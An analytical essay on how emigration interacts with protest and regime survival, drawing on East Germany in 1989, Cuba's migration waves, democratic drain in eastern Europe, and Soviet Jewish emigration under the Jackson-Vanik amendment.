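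On 9 October many people expected the police to shoot, as Chinese troops had done around Tiananmen Square in June. The police held back, 70,000 people marched, and the crowds doubled and then doubled again. On 18 October the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, forced out Erich Honecker, who had led the country since 1971, and replaced him with Egon Krenz.

Krenz promised reform, and on 1 November reopened the border with Czechoslovakia. His government soon let people travel on from there to West Germany, which gave them a way around the Wall. On 9 November Günter Schabowski, the Politburo's spokesman, announced new travel rules on live television. Officials had meant people to start applying for visas the next morning, but he said the rules took effect immediately. Crowds went to the crossing points in Berlin, and the guards, who had no orders, let them through.

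### How did departures bring people into the streets?

Some scholars have attributed the 1989 revolution almost entirely to emigration. Claus Offe and Jürgen Habermas called it a revolution of exit and not of voice, though Habermas later gave more weight to the demonstrations. Bleiker objects that the largest demonstrations came just before the leadership's main decisions. For example, Honecker fell from power two days after the march of 16 October. But the timing cannot settle the matter, because emigration was also very high in those weeks.

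Hirschman revised his theory partly because of Detlef Pollack, a sociologist of religion in Leipzig who watched the demonstrations from close by. Pollack pointed out that exit (emigration) and voice (protest) had increased together in 1989, whereas Hirschman had described one as rising when the other fell.

Part of the explanation is that exit had become public. During the emigration wave of 1984, a Protestant bishop lamented that people were leaving secretly and silently. In 1989, television showed them leaving by the trainload. Would-be emigrants had to demonstrate to get out at all, which gave other people a crowd to join or argue with. Mueller (1999), in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989*, goes further and argues that leaving together was itself collective action, and often the only kind open to ordinary people under such a regime. That argument fits the embassy occupations well, but is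 less convincing for a family slipping over the border at night.

Departures also changed what people could expect of one another. Lohmann describes a game that contains no emigration but shows why such expectations matter. Ten people would all like to overthrow the regime, which falls if at least three of them revolt. Each knows only the harm she herself would suffer by taking part, and joins if that is less than the chance that her joining will make the difference. The game has three equilibria, or patterns of behaviour that sustain themselves once everybody expects them, in which each person joins with a probability of 0, about 4 per cent or about 28 per cent. The regime is completely safe in the first, almost completely safe in the second, and falls more than half the time in the third. The people and their grievances are the same in all three, so an event that makes everyone expect the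 others to be more likely to join could lead them to revolt. The flight through Hungary may have been such an event.

Lohmann disagreed with Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern, who held that East Germans protested because they overestimated their personal influence. The three had surveyed 1,300 people in Leipzig in late 1990, and many said they had thought their own participation would matter. Lohmann replied that by then everyone knew the protests had succeeded, which would affect anybody's memory of what they had believed. The belief is also not necessarily mistaken, since each person in her game has some chance of being decisive.

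### When does emigration start to drain protest?

Even if emigration encourages protest, it also removes potential protesters. In a circle of ten friends, one departure shows the other nine how bad things have become, but after six departures the remaining four may have nobody left they trust enough to march with. Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim therefore expected protest to rise with emigration at first and fall at higher levels. They tested this in a 2003 article that compared emigration and protest in East Germany's counties during 1989.

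A simple equation for such a curve is *P* = *a* + *bX* − *cX*<sup>2</sup>, where *P* is protest and *X* is the percentage of the population that has left. If *b* and *c* are both positive, protest peaks when *X* equals *b*/2*c*. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, for example, the peak comes when 2 per cent have left. Pfaff and Kim found a curve of this shape. In counties with moderate emigration, more departures went with more protest, but protest was weaker where emigration was very heavy.

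In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, Pfaff (2006) uses police reports, party records, church documents and dissident manifestos alongside the county statistics. He argues that the exodus gave protesters a focal point, an event they could respond to together without organising beforehand. Comparing East Germany with China, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, he suggests that mobilisation under a tightly centralised regime that watches its people closely needs a trigger from outside the political system.

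The curve is plausible, and it reconciles Hirschman's two accounts, since the seesaw would return once enough people had gone. But the statistics don't fully establish it, because counties with heavy emigration may have differed in other ways that also affected protest. Most East Germans could also see the embassies and the trains on West German television, so a departure from Dresden might encourage a demonstrator in Leipzig. Comparing counties can detect the effect of neighbours leaving, but it misses any effect the exodus had on the whole country at once.

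### Soviet troops, debt and a state without a nation

In 1953 East Germans had been leaving in great numbers and half a million people revolted, but the SED survived because Soviet troops intervened. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev would not send them. This difference makes it very hard to argue that emigration alone brought down the regime. The 1989 exodus also depended on Soviet policy, because Hungary could hardly have opened its border against Moscow's will. Honecker played a part too, although in exile in Chile he blamed Gorbachev for everything. He still had an army, a police force and the Stasi, and somebody had to decide on 9 October not to use them.

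East Germany was also deeply in debt to Western banks and governments. At the end of October its chief planner told the Politburo that just stopping the debt from growing would require cutting living standards by a quarter or more. Later calculations put the debt well below his estimate, but the leaders were acting on that estimate. Debt made it harder for them to ease discontent with consumer goods, and shooting demonstrators would have risked the West German credit they needed. Debt is a much weaker explanation for why people filled the streets in October rather than a year earlier.

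The lack of a separate national identity also made reform more dangerous for the SED than for the communist parties of Poland and Hungary. The sociologist Ulrich Beck remarked that Poland without communism would still be Poland, whereas East Germany without communism would be part of the Federal Republic. Polish and Hungarian communists could give up their monopoly of power and still hope for some role in their country. For the SED, reforms generous enough to keep people at home would also remove the reason for having a separate state. That made *C* exceptionally high in 1989, as it probably had been in 1961.

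*L* had become unbearable as well. Bleiker describes staff shortages in hospitals, transport and industry, with army units sent in to help. He cites Peter Thal's estimate that every 10,000 emigrants cost the country ten billion marks in lost labour. That is a million marks each, more than most East Germans earned in a lifetime, so most of this loss lay in the future and the unfilled hospital shifts were more urgent. At the beginning of October the party's newspaper had told readers to shed no tears for the refugees, but by 12 October the Politburo was declaring that socialism needed everybody. Schabowski later wrote that Krenz's new leadership had concluded that the regime could not survive prolonged mass emigration. The leadership's actions at the time support his account, though politicians' memoirs are often self-serving.

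The regime's remaining option was to close the border again, and it tried. After it stopped free travel to Czechoslovakia on 3 October, the crowd in Leipzig nearly tripled within a week. Closing the border had been the easiest option in 1961 because Moscow supported it and few people protested. By November 1989 the regime could not safely let people leave or keep them in, and no concession it offered was enough.

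Exit accounts for much of the timing and speed of this collapse. East Germany had only small opposition groups before the summer of 1989, and nothing else that summer reached so many people at once. But Poland and Hungary gave up one-party rule without a mass exodus, so the SED would probably have faced a serious challenge fairly soon anyway. Many of the people who had chanted "we're staying here" wanted a reformed, independent East Germany, which the continuing departures helped to make impossible.

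About 2,000 people a day were still leaving in early 1990. Demonstrators now carried the slogan that they would stay if the Deutschmark came and go to it if it did not. This was almost exactly the threat of exit that the theory describes, and it worked. The parties brought the first free election forward from May to March, and in July East Germans received the West German currency. The largest concession came from the government in Bonn, which had to house the new arrivals and wanted East Germans to stay at home.

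## Does letting opponents leave make a dictatorship safer?

The East German government that fell in 1989 had for years used emigration to get rid of its critics. In 1976 its interior minister told colleagues privately that the state should release people with a "hostile, negative attitude" who kept asking to leave, because this would limit the political damage. The following year, officials received a secret order on how to choose them.

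A regime that lets opponents leave while keeping the people it needs is using emigration as a targeted safety valve. Nineteenth-century governments mostly did not choose which discontented subjects left, but a state that controls its border can refuse a surgeon and release a troublesome preacher. One East German preacher, who had organised pacifist services for teenagers and criticised pollution in his sermons, got permission to leave after five months. The ruler's loss *L* from the departure of someone like him is negative, meaning the ruler gains when he goes, so his wish to leave puts no pressure on the ruler.

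Letting opponents leave can cost a ruler less than jailing them or buying them off. Erich Mielke, who ran the Stasi, complained that political prisoners sat in his jails eating the state's food. Better flats or jobs may keep discontented people quiet, but the ruler has to keep providing them and never learns whether less would have been enough. Allowing people to apply to leave also helps the ruler find out who opposes him, because applicants identify themselves while other opponents have good reason to hide their views.

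About four in five autocracies today restrict their citizens' right to leave in some way. A government can change its mind about whether a critic does less harm at home or abroad. China took the artist Ai Weiwei's passport in 2011, during a crackdown on critics, then returned it in 2015 and let him go abroad.

### Why punish people the state wants to lose?

If a state lets its opponents emigrate, anyone who merely wants to leave has a reason to become one. An electrician who dislikes his flat but has never criticised the party might see his neighbour hang a protest banner and get an exit visa, then hang a banner himself. The regime would then have a second protest to deal with and might lose an electrician it wanted to keep.

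East Germany deterred less determined applicants by making it painful to apply to leave. Suppose leaving is worth 10 to a committed dissident and 4 to an electrician. If applying carries no penalty, both apply. If it means losing a career and facing several years of interrogations, and both rate that harm at 6, only the dissident applies. Economists call this screening, because what people will put up with shows how badly they want something.

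In practice, officials first offered a better flat or job to anyone who withdrew their application. They normally refused a first application to see who would apply again. Those who persisted, and their relatives, might lose their jobs or university places, and some applicants went to prison. Applying to leave was illegal until 1983.

Punishing people who ask to leave is supposed to show how determined they are to go, but it can also make them more determined. A teacher whom the state has demoted to manual work for asking to leave has less reason to stay than before.

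### Whom did officials in East Berlin release?

Michel, Miller and Peters tested whether the policy worked this way in practice. They drew 600 files at random from nearly 28,000 in East Berlin's civilian archive, all open at some time in the 1980s. Of the 600, 540 were applications to emigrate. Research assistants read them on site and recorded each applicant's age, job, reasons and conduct, and how officials responded. Their definition of active opposition included joining a dissident group, protesting, contacting a Western embassy or journalist, and leaving the party for political reasons.

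Officials approved 29 per cent of first applications. Active opposition raised the chance of approval by about 12 percentage points, a relative increase of roughly half, and more threatening kinds, such as protest, raised it by 20 points. Private dislike of socialism made no difference. The effect of opposition was nearly three times as large for people on their fourth or later application as for first-time applicants, which is consistent with officials taking persistence as proof of determination.

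Opponents were also about 15 percentage points more likely to face surveillance or prison for applying to leave. If someone deciding whether to hang up a banner had faced exactly these odds, doing so would have made sense only if she valued leaving at least about 1.3 times as much as avoiding surveillance or prison. Those odds would deter many people from hanging one up.

Age and occupation strongly affected an applicant's chances of getting permission to leave. Just over 60 per cent of applicants over sixty got it, compared with about a quarter of younger ones. A professional's chances were less than half those of an unemployed person. Officials wrote in some files that losing a doctor or nurse would do unjustifiable harm to the sick. They also punished professionals less, presumably because a surgeon under arrest could not treat patients either.

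Michel, Miller and Peters had to rely on the regime's own records to identify opponents, and officials who watched someone closely would find more to write down. The result held when they accounted for the thickness of each file, and when they excluded 1984 and 1989, the two least typical years. Ransom from West Germany does not explain the result either, since only about 2 per cent of the files mention a payment.

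The files are therefore good evidence that East Germany selected its emigrants. Whether this selection made the government safer depends on what the people who stayed did next.

### The reform of 1983

East Germany tested this on a large scale in 1984, partly under outside pressure. Western banks had stopped lending to communist countries after Poland crushed the Solidarity trade union, and East Germany was close to bankruptcy. West Germany agreed to two loans of a billion marks each and asked for easier travel and emigration in return. At the same time, a European security conference in Madrid was finishing an agreement that required governments to decide family reunification requests within six months. The Soviet Union wanted the conference to make progress on disarmament, so it pressed East Germany to sign.

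In September 1983 East Germany published an order that gave emigration a legal basis for the first time. People with family abroad could now apply to join them, and East Germans counted even very distant cousins as family. First-time applications rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984. The government decided to use the occasion to get rid of opponents and criminals and end the problem. About 74,000 people left in 1984 and 57,000 in 1985, a total of 65,200 more than at the earlier average rate.

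The emigration policy was less well targeted than the government had intended. In the first half of 1983, 40 per cent of emigrants were pensioners. A year later, pensioners and former prisoners together made up less than a tenth, and three-quarters of emigrants were of working age.

The political scientist Hans Lueders used the state's own crime database to study what happened afterwards. Crime is a reasonable measure because the government wanted to be rid of offenders, and because trying to cross the border without permission was itself a crime. Lueders compared how crime changed after the 1984 departures in counties that had lost an above-average share of their people and in the rest. For example, suppose arrests at the border rise from 10 to 15 in a county that few people left and from 10 to 35 in one that many left. The national trend accounts for 5 of the extra 25 arrests in the second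 county, and the remaining 20 may be related to the departures.

| Type of crime | Change in high-emigration counties relative to the others, 1985 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crime | down about 6 per cent | still down about 7 per cent in 1989 |
| Attempts to cross the border | down about 15 per cent | sharply up from 1987 |
| Other political crime | down about 13 per cent | no clear change |

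Over the whole period after the reform, ordinary crime in the high-emigration counties was about 9 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, while border crime more than tripled. The fall in ordinary crime is the weaker finding, since it disappears when Lueders counts crimes per resident. The rise in border crime remains under that check and many others.

Closer policing probably does not explain the rise in arrests, because the border force changed little in these years. Successful escapes also rose, from about 3,450 a year to 5,550 according to West German figures. If the only change had been that guards got better at catching people, fewer should have escaped.

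### How one departure led to the next

An internal East German report estimated that each exit the state permitted led one or two more people to apply. If that was right, the government could never clear the queue by approving applications, because each approval would add at least as many names as it removed.

This was partly because emigrants left relatives behind. Before 1984 a woman in Dresden might have had nobody in the West except a great-uncle. Once her brother had moved to Cologne, she had legal grounds for applying to leave, somewhere to stay, and someone who could ask West German organisations to take up her case.

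East Germans also noticed that people who defied the state were allowed to leave, and more applicants began to defy it openly, for instance by tying white ribbons to their car aerials. Screening had been meant to prevent this. Newspapers did not discuss emigration, so this knowledge spread by word of mouth, which helps explain why the new demand to leave appeared in the places that had already lost the most people. Petitions to the government about exit visas also rose by about half in those counties compared with the others.

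The exodus still harmed the opposition. Dissident groups lost members so fast in 1984 that some could not function for a time, and the remaining members often barely knew one another. There is some evidence that places with more emigration in the 1980s had smaller protests in 1989. The government therefore had fewer organised critics, but many more people whose only demand was to leave.

For several years that exchange helped the East German government, because people caught at the border are less dangerous to a police state than a group planning to replace the government. It began to hurt the government when Hungary opened its border. The government could no longer choose who left, and tens of thousands of citizens were already waiting to go.

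### Cuba's open ports

Cuba's communist government kept most people in for long periods and then opened a way out when pressure rose, rather than releasing a steady number each year. The Straits of Florida made it hard to leave without permission, so the government had less need of a wall.

About 200,000 people, many of them professionals and property owners, left Cuba in the first years after the 1959 revolution, before the missile crisis of 1962 ended direct flights. In September 1965 Fidel Castro announced that Cubans with relatives in the United States could leave by boat from the port of Camarioca. About 3,000 did so before the two governments agreed on regular flights, which carried roughly 260,000 more by 1973. Cuba did not let men of military age leave, and it delayed some skilled workers. Applicants generally lost their jobs, and many had to work in the fields until they could leave.

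The next opening began in April 1980, when Castro withdrew the guards from the Peruvian embassy in Havana after a dispute over asylum seekers. More than 10,000 people crowded into the grounds within days, and he responded by letting Cuban Americans collect their relatives from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 people left in some five months. Officials put several thousand current and former political prisoners on the boats, along with criminals, people with mental illnesses and the chronically sick, whose care would then fall to the United States. Most of the emigrants belonged to none of these groups.

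The government screened its applicants here too, more publicly than East Germany did. It organised "acts of repudiation", in which crowds beat would-be emigrants or pelted them with eggs. One man remembered his schoolteacher ordering the class to vandalise the homes of families who were leaving.

The third wave followed the loss of Soviet aid, which had shrunk the economy by about a third. On 5 August 1994 crowds rioted on the Havana seafront in the largest protest since the revolution. Within days Castro said his government would no longer stop people from leaving, and about 35,000 put to sea on rafts and in small boats. The departures stopped in September, when Cuba agreed with the United States to police its beaches again.

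In January 2013 Cuba replaced its general exit controls with selective ones. It abolished the exit permit, so most people needed only a passport and another country's visa to leave. The government kept the power to refuse passports in the public interest, and it still stopped some dissidents from travelling. In 2015 it reimposed permits on medical specialists.

Cuba's largest exodus followed protests in July 2021, when thousands of people demonstrated in dozens of towns and the police arrested more than a thousand. That November Nicaragua, whose government was friendly to Cuba's, stopped requiring visas from Cubans, which gave them a land route to the United States. American border officials recorded more than 600,000 encounters with Cubans over the next three years. By the official count, Cuba's population fell from 11.1 million at the end of 2021 to about 9.7 million at the end of 2024,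 mainly through emigration. The Cuban demographer Juan Carlos Albizu-Campos puts the 2024 figure closer to 8 million. Even the official loss is about 12 per cent in three years, compared with 15 per cent in East Germany over the twelve years before it built the Wall.

### Using emigrants against another state

Castro's openings were meant partly to put pressure on Washington. Kelly Greenhill, a political scientist, calls this coercive engineered migration, in which a government creates or threatens an outflow of people to extract something from the state that would have to receive them. In *Weapons of Mass Migration* (2010) she counted more than fifty attempts since 1951 and judged that in over half of them the government got all or nearly all of what it wanted. Governments probably make such threats mostly when they expect them to work, so threats made at random would succeed less often.

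In 1994 Castro obtained a promise of at least 20,000 American visas a year, and the United States stopped automatically admitting people it picked up at sea. He wanted an end to the American trade embargo far more, but he did not get it. He gained even less from the 1980 Mariel boatlift, apart from the departure of the people he had chosen to let go.

A ruler can threaten another country by letting people leave for it. This threat is stronger when that country does not want them, whereas a citizen's own threat to leave is stronger when another country does want her. Castro could frighten Florida with the prospect of 100,000 arrivals. East Germany could hardly frighten West Germany in the same way, since West Germany regarded the arrivals as its own citizens and sometimes paid for their release.

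A government can even use foreign migrants to put pressure on a neighbour. In 2021 Belarus encouraged migrants from the Middle East to fly in and then pushed them towards the Polish border. Poland sent troops and built a fence. The migrants suffered, and Belarus gained very little from the policy.

### Why did Cuba's government outlast every wave?

The simplest explanation is that letting people leave reduced unrest, but the order of events also fits repression. The Havana riot of August 1994 was not repeated once people could leave by sea. After the protests of 2021, some of the most visible organisers went abroad. Yunior García, a playwright who had called a march for that November, flew to Spain after crowds surrounded his flat. The police also arrested people in both years, and the long prison sentences that followed the 2021 protests may have silenced as many people as the flights to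 Nicaragua did.

Comparison with East Germany suggests other reasons why Cuba's regime survived emigration. Cuba's rulers had their own army and did not need Soviet troops to put down a revolt. There was no richer Cuban state next door for the island to join, so even a huge loss of people did not threaten the country's existence. Each wave before 2021 came through an opening that Castro could close again, usually within months, whereas the SED lost that control when Hungary opened its border with Austria.

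Emigration also hurt Cuba's rulers less than its scale suggests. Soviet aid paid for much of what the state did for thirty years, and Venezuelan oil later replaced part of that aid. Emigrants sent money home, which helped support their families at no cost to the government.

Cuba's leaders did make some concessions. They reopened farmers' markets in October 1994, weeks after the rafters left, and legalised small and medium-sized private companies in August 2021. Officials had been discussing the second reform before the protests, so emigration and unrest may only have sped it up. No wave of emigration brought free elections or legal opposition parties, which would have threatened the government's hold on power.

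By 2026 Cubans had more reason to leave but fewer places to go. The United States had closed most of their routes into the country in 2025, and Cuba lost its Venezuelan oil early in 2026 after American forces seized Venezuela's president. Some Cubans went to Brazil or Spain instead. If emigration did much to keep the government in power, the government should be in more danger with the route to Florida closed than when hundreds of thousands were leaving.

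### Is there less unrest where people can leave?

Two countries are too few to show how common such effects are. Comparing many countries is also difficult, because bad government both drives people out and provokes protest, so a simple comparison might make emigration look like a cause of unrest. Miller and Peters (2018), in *Restraining the Huddled Masses*, dealt with this by using each country's geography and its social and economic conditions to estimate how many people would leave and where they would go. They used half a century of data on migration between pairs of countries.

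In "Restraining the Huddled Masses" (2020), Michael Miller and Margaret Peters found that dictatorships with more expected economic emigration lasted longer and restricted exit less. But when emigrants went disproportionately to democracies, their home countries were more likely to become democratic, and rulers restricted exit in response. A dictator whose workers go to the Gulf monarchies therefore seems to have less to fear than one whose workers go to France.

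The evidence on unrest mostly fits the idea that emigration acts as a safety valve. Peters and Miller (2022), in *Emigration and Political Contestation*, found that more emigration went with less political violence and fewer protests and strikes. They attribute this to aggrieved people being able to leave and to emigration's economic benefits for those who stay. Barry, Clay and colleagues (2014), in *Freedom of foreign movement, economic opportunities abroad, and protest in non-democratic regimes*, argue that freedom to leave lowers unrest under non-democratic regimes only in some circumstances. As their title suggests, these depend partly on what people could earn abroad.

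Fewer strikes this year do not guarantee that a regime will last another twenty. East Germany's safety valve would have looked successful in 1985, but the same counties looked much worse by 1987. The Africa Center, an American defence institute that studies African security, warns authoritarian governments of a slower reversal. Emigration relieves them at first, but emigrants who have lived in democracies may later help to inspire movements at home.

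### Do the most democratic citizens leave first?

Emigration also gradually helps the ruler if people with liberal views leave at a higher rate than others. Each departure then makes the remaining population a little easier to govern badly, even if nobody planned it. The political scientist Justin Gest calls this democratic drain. In his 2026 essay *The Democratic Drain*, he reports from Gallup surveys in some 120 countries that dissatisfaction with government is among the strongest predictors of wanting to leave. He argues that opposition parties lose voters this way, and that civic groups lose organisers and donors.

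The most detailed evidence comes from eleven countries in central and eastern Europe, most of which joined the European Union in 2004. By 2019 about 8.8 million of their citizens lived in western Europe, equal to 8.5 per cent of the population at home. *Mass Emigration and the Erosion of Liberal Democracy* (Auer and Schaub, 2024) uses a large European survey to compare these emigrants with the people who stayed. The emigrants were younger and better educated, but they differed more in being more liberal, by about half a standard deviation.

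Some of that gap probably comes from how liberalism was measured. Two of the three questions were about immigration, which immigrants have an obvious reason to approve of. A second measure, based on questions about open-mindedness and independence, gave a gap of only about a fifth of a standard deviation. That is still a real difference, and life in the West does not seem to have caused most of it, since even recent arrivals were far more liberal than people in their home countries.

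Turnout among emigrants from these countries was about 7 per cent, compared with 58 per cent at home. To estimate how the emigrants would have voted, Auer and Schaub matched each emigrant with a similar person who had stayed. About 35 per cent of the matched group voted for liberal parties, compared with 22 per cent of residents generally. Auer and Schaub conclude that liberal parties across the region lose more than half a million votes at each round of elections.

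This effect is smaller than it sounds. The calculation counts all 8.8 million emigrants, including children. If emigrants had stayed and made up a tenth of all voters, the liberal share would have risen only from 22 to 23.3 per cent. That increase can decide a close election, but it would not have stopped most of the region's illiberal governments from winning.

Auer and Schaub also found that a country's liberal democracy scores tended to fall the year after more people left. It is hard to tell whether the departures caused the decline, because people who expect their government to shut down the courts may leave before it does.

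*Does Immigration Lead to ‘Democratic Drain’ and Illiberalism in Native Countries?*, The UnPopulist's review of Gest's book, makes the same objection and adds that Gest mostly surveyed people who were thinking of leaving, many of whom will never go. On his scale, where a lower score is more liberal, would-be emigrants from eastern Europe scored 0.41 and their compatriots 0.44. Gest himself grants that the difference is not large.

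The reviewer also points to Syria and Hungary. At least a quarter of Syria's people fled during the civil war, and rebels still overthrew Bashar al-Assad in 2024. Hungarians can move freely to richer countries in the European Union, and in 2026 the opposition defeated Viktor Orbán by a wide margin.

Syria is a poor test because an army took Damascus, and the views of the remaining voters had little to do with it. Hungary is a better test, and it shows that a government can lose power even after many liberal citizens have left, at least where the opposition can still win an election. But Orbán had been in office for sixteen years when he lost, and nobody can say whether he would have lost sooner if fewer of his opponents had moved to Vienna and Berlin.

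The best evidence that emigration can strengthen those who stay comes from Sweden. The economists Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz compared areas that lost many people to America in the nineteenth century, after unusually severe frosts ruined harvests, with areas that lost fewer. Because local politics did not cause the frosts, this comparison largely avoids reverse causation. Areas that lost more people later had more political activism and more inclusive institutions. Karadja and Prawitz think the workers who remained could bargain harder because they too could leave.

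Employers in rural Sweden needed the workers who were emigrating and could not close the ports. East Germany's rulers, by contrast, could choose who left until 1989, and Cuba's rulers had foreign subsidies and a sea that made leaving harder. Where rulers have such advantages, emigration is more likely to deprive the people who stay of allies than to improve their bargaining position.

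## Can outside pressure force a state to let its people go?

Citizens behind a closed border have little bargaining power, but a foreign government may be able to negotiate on their behalf. The best-known attempt concerned the Jews of the Soviet Union, which gave its citizens no general freedom to emigrate. *Soviet Aliya Figures*, published by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, a news service, shows that at most about 3,000 Soviet Jews reached Israel in any year between 1951 and 1970. Emigration then rose sharply, and about 291,000 Jews and their relatives left between 1970 and 1988, according to *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union* (Tolts, 2021). American politicians tried to increase emigration further by making trade depend on it.

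### How the exit visa worked

A Soviet Jew applying for an exit visa first needed an invitation from a relative in Israel. JTA's *Degrading Process Discourages Many Soviet Jews from Applying for Visas* reports that the Finnish embassy in Tel Aviv certified the papers, because the Soviet Union had broken off relations with Israel in 1967. The applicant then took them to OVIR, the Soviet visa office, with a character reference from his employer. When he asked for the reference, everyone at work learned that he wanted to leave, and his colleagues would "discuss" his case at a meeting.

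Close relatives staying behind had to consent to the departure. *A Chronicle of Current Events*, an underground journal that Soviet dissidents typed and passed from hand to hand, reported many such cases. Its *General (1-13)* (2024) describes one in which OVIR would not accept the papers of Leonid Varvak, a seriously ill diabetic in Kiev, because his mother-in-law had not agreed to her daughter's departure. He tried to notify her formally through a notary, but the notary's office refused to forward his letter because the Ministry of Justice had forbidden it to accept letters containing the words "Israel" and "OVIR".

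People who were refused permission to leave became known as refuseniks. Many had lost their jobs for applying, and the state could imprison the unemployed for "parasitism". A student who applied risked expulsion and then conscription, and the state could later refuse him because he might have learned secrets during his military service. Mark Lutsker applied in 1972 and soon got his call-up papers, according to A Chronicle of Current Events' *Exit Visas and Call-up Papers, 1971-1975* (2024). Another applicant, Alexander Silnitsky, went to a labour camp for two years. Before his trial the KGB, the security police, told his father to stop relatives abroad from sending protest telegrams, or the family would lose its permission to leave.

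The secrecy rule often applied to engineers and scientists who had never served in the army. It had no reliable time limit, and refuseniks were still demanding a five-year maximum in the late 1980s, according to the Wende Museum's *The Emigration Process from 1987 to 1989*.

In May 1976, refuseniks meeting with officials asked for a published law, like the one on pensions, so that people could know in advance whether they qualified to leave. One official replied that his office judged each case on its merits, "according to the interests of the State" (A Chronicle of Current Events, *Negotiations in Central Committee, May 1976*, 2024). Vague rules let the Soviet state choose its emigrants, much as East Germany did, and raise or lower their number without changing any law.

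### The education tax

On 3 August 1972 the Soviet government decreed that emigrants to non-socialist countries must repay the cost of their higher education. The former refusenik Yuli Kosharovsky lists the charges in the Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*: 4,500 to 12,000 roubles for a degree, depending on the type of diploma, 5,100 more for a candidate's degree (roughly a Western doctorate), and 6,400 more for the higher Soviet doctorate. Every adult emigrant already paid about 900 roubles for the visa and the loss of citizenship. Young engineers earned 100 to 120 roubles a month, so even the cheapest diploma cost more than three years' pay.

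Ten refusenik scientists, led by the physical chemist Benjamin Levich, wrote to the West that the tax would turn educated Jews into slaves. Levich's own family would have owed over 100,000 roubles. On 19 September police detained 31 people from a group that took a petition to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. Senator Abraham Ribicoff told Time (*Ransom for Soviet Jews?*) that he did not see how anyone in Congress could vote for trade concessions to a country "trading in human lives".

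That threat mattered because the two governments were about to sign a trade agreement, which Congress would have to approve. In October 1972 Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik introduced legislation to make the trade benefits conditional on free emigration. Jackson formally presented his amendment to the new trade bill on 16 March 1973, on behalf of 77 of the 100 senators.

The Politburo met four days later, and Kosharovsky's chapter includes extracts from its minutes. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained that the tax was endangering his visit to the United States. He read out that it had raised 4,427,000 roubles from 912 people in 1972 and 1,561,375 from 393 people in the first two months of 1973. "Why do we need this million?" he asked. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, reported that officials had stopped collecting the tax that Monday. Brezhnev wanted to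 keep the decree and give the new instructions only by word of mouth, because some officials might "blurt out that these are tactical steps".

These minutes are the best evidence that outside pressure changed Soviet policy, since they record the reasons the leaders gave in private. But the concession was small. A KGB study prepared for the same debate found that only about one in eight Jewish emigrants had a degree, according to The Forward's *Declassified KGB Study Illuminates Early Years of Soviet Jewish Emigration*. Brezhnev also told his colleagues to hold on to academicians and even mid-level specialists, which the state could still do by refusing visas.

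Moscow then assured President Richard Nixon that it would keep exempting emigrants from the tax, with no time limit. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger read the message aloud to American Jewish leaders, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces it. The message also claimed that 95.5 per cent of those who applied to go to Israel in 1972 had got permission. That figure presumably left out people like Varvak, whose papers OVIR would not accept.

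### What the Jackson–Vanik amendment said

Nixon and Kissinger thought the assurance settled the matter, but Jackson wanted free emigration, not just the end of one tax. Kissinger arranged talks with the Soviet ambassador about an annual number of emigrants both sides could accept, and Jackson proposed 60,000. President Gerald Ford signed the amendment into law on 3 January 1975, as section 402 of the Trade Act of 1974.

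Pregelj (2005), in *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, explains its clauses for Congress. It covered "nonmarket economy" countries, which in practice meant communist ones, but exempted any that already had normal trading status with the United States on the day it became law. That left out Poland and Yugoslavia. A country fell foul of it by doing any of the following:

1. denying its citizens the right or opportunity to emigrate;
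2. charging more than a nominal tax on emigration or on the documents it required;
3. charging a citizen more than a nominal tax, fee or fine because he wanted to emigrate.

Such a country could not have most-favoured-nation status, which means only the ordinary tariffs that most trading partners pay. It also could not receive American government credits, credit guarantees or investment guarantees, and the President could not sign a commercial agreement with it.

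A country could regain these benefits in two ways. The President could report to Congress every six months that the country was not violating the conditions. Or he could waive the conditions for a year at a time, if he judged that a waiver would substantially promote free emigration and had received assurances about the country's future practice. Congress could vote to overturn a renewal but never managed to.

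The waiver therefore let a President reward partial improvement. Romania got one in April 1975, Hungary in 1978 and China in 1979. The Soviet Union got one only on 29 December 1990, a year before it dissolved. Russia got one in 1992, and in 1994 the President found it in full compliance, but Congress did not lift the amendment for Russia until December 2012.

The Soviet government rejected the whole arrangement in January 1975, calling the amendment interference in its internal affairs. By then the trade bill had also become less attractive, because Senator Adlai Stevenson III had added a 300 million dollar limit on credits. Kosharovsky thinks this limit removed nearly all of the amendment's effect, since Moscow had so little to gain by complying.

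### Did it help or harm?

The first two entries in the table are JTA's counts of arrivals in Israel alone. The rest add together Tolts's figures for emigrants to Israel and to other countries.

| Year | Jewish emigrants (thousands) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 0.2 | |
| 1969 | 3.0 | |
| 1970 | 1.0 | |
| 1971 | 13.1 | Soviet leaders relax the limits |
| 1972 | 31.7 | Education tax from August |
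| 1973 | 34.8 | Collection of the tax stops in March |
| 1974 | 20.6 | Congress passes the Trade Act in December |
| 1975 | 13.2 | The act becomes law; Moscow rejects its terms |
| 1976 | 14.3 | |
| 1977 | 16.8 | |
| 1978 | 28.9 | |
| 1979 | 51.4 | Peak; Soviet troops enter Afghanistan in December |
| 1980 | 21.5 | |
| 1981 | 9.5 | |
| 1982 | 2.7 | |
| 1983 | 1.3 | |
| 1984 | 0.9 | |
| 1985 | 1.2 | Mikhail Gorbachev takes power |
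| 1986 | 0.9 | |
| 1987 | 8.2 | Gorbachev begins to loosen the rules |
| 1988 | 19.0 | |
| 1989 | 69.5 | |
| 1990 | 200.2 | American waiver in December |
| 1991 | 191.0 | |

Critics of the amendment point out that emigration rose steeply in 1972 and 1973, during the easing of superpower relations known as détente, and was far lower in 1975, the year the law took effect. Kissinger had warned of this and wanted to keep pressing the Soviet government privately, so that it could give way without appearing to. Nixon told the Jewish leaders in April 1973 that a law would make the Soviet Union back down "before the whole world".

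But the fall started too early for the law to explain all of it. Emigration dropped by 41 per cent in 1974, before Congress passed the law, and by another 36 per cent in 1975. The October 1973 war had probably also made Israel less attractive to emigrants. The law did not prevent record emigration in 1979, when its conditions were fully in force against the Soviet Union.

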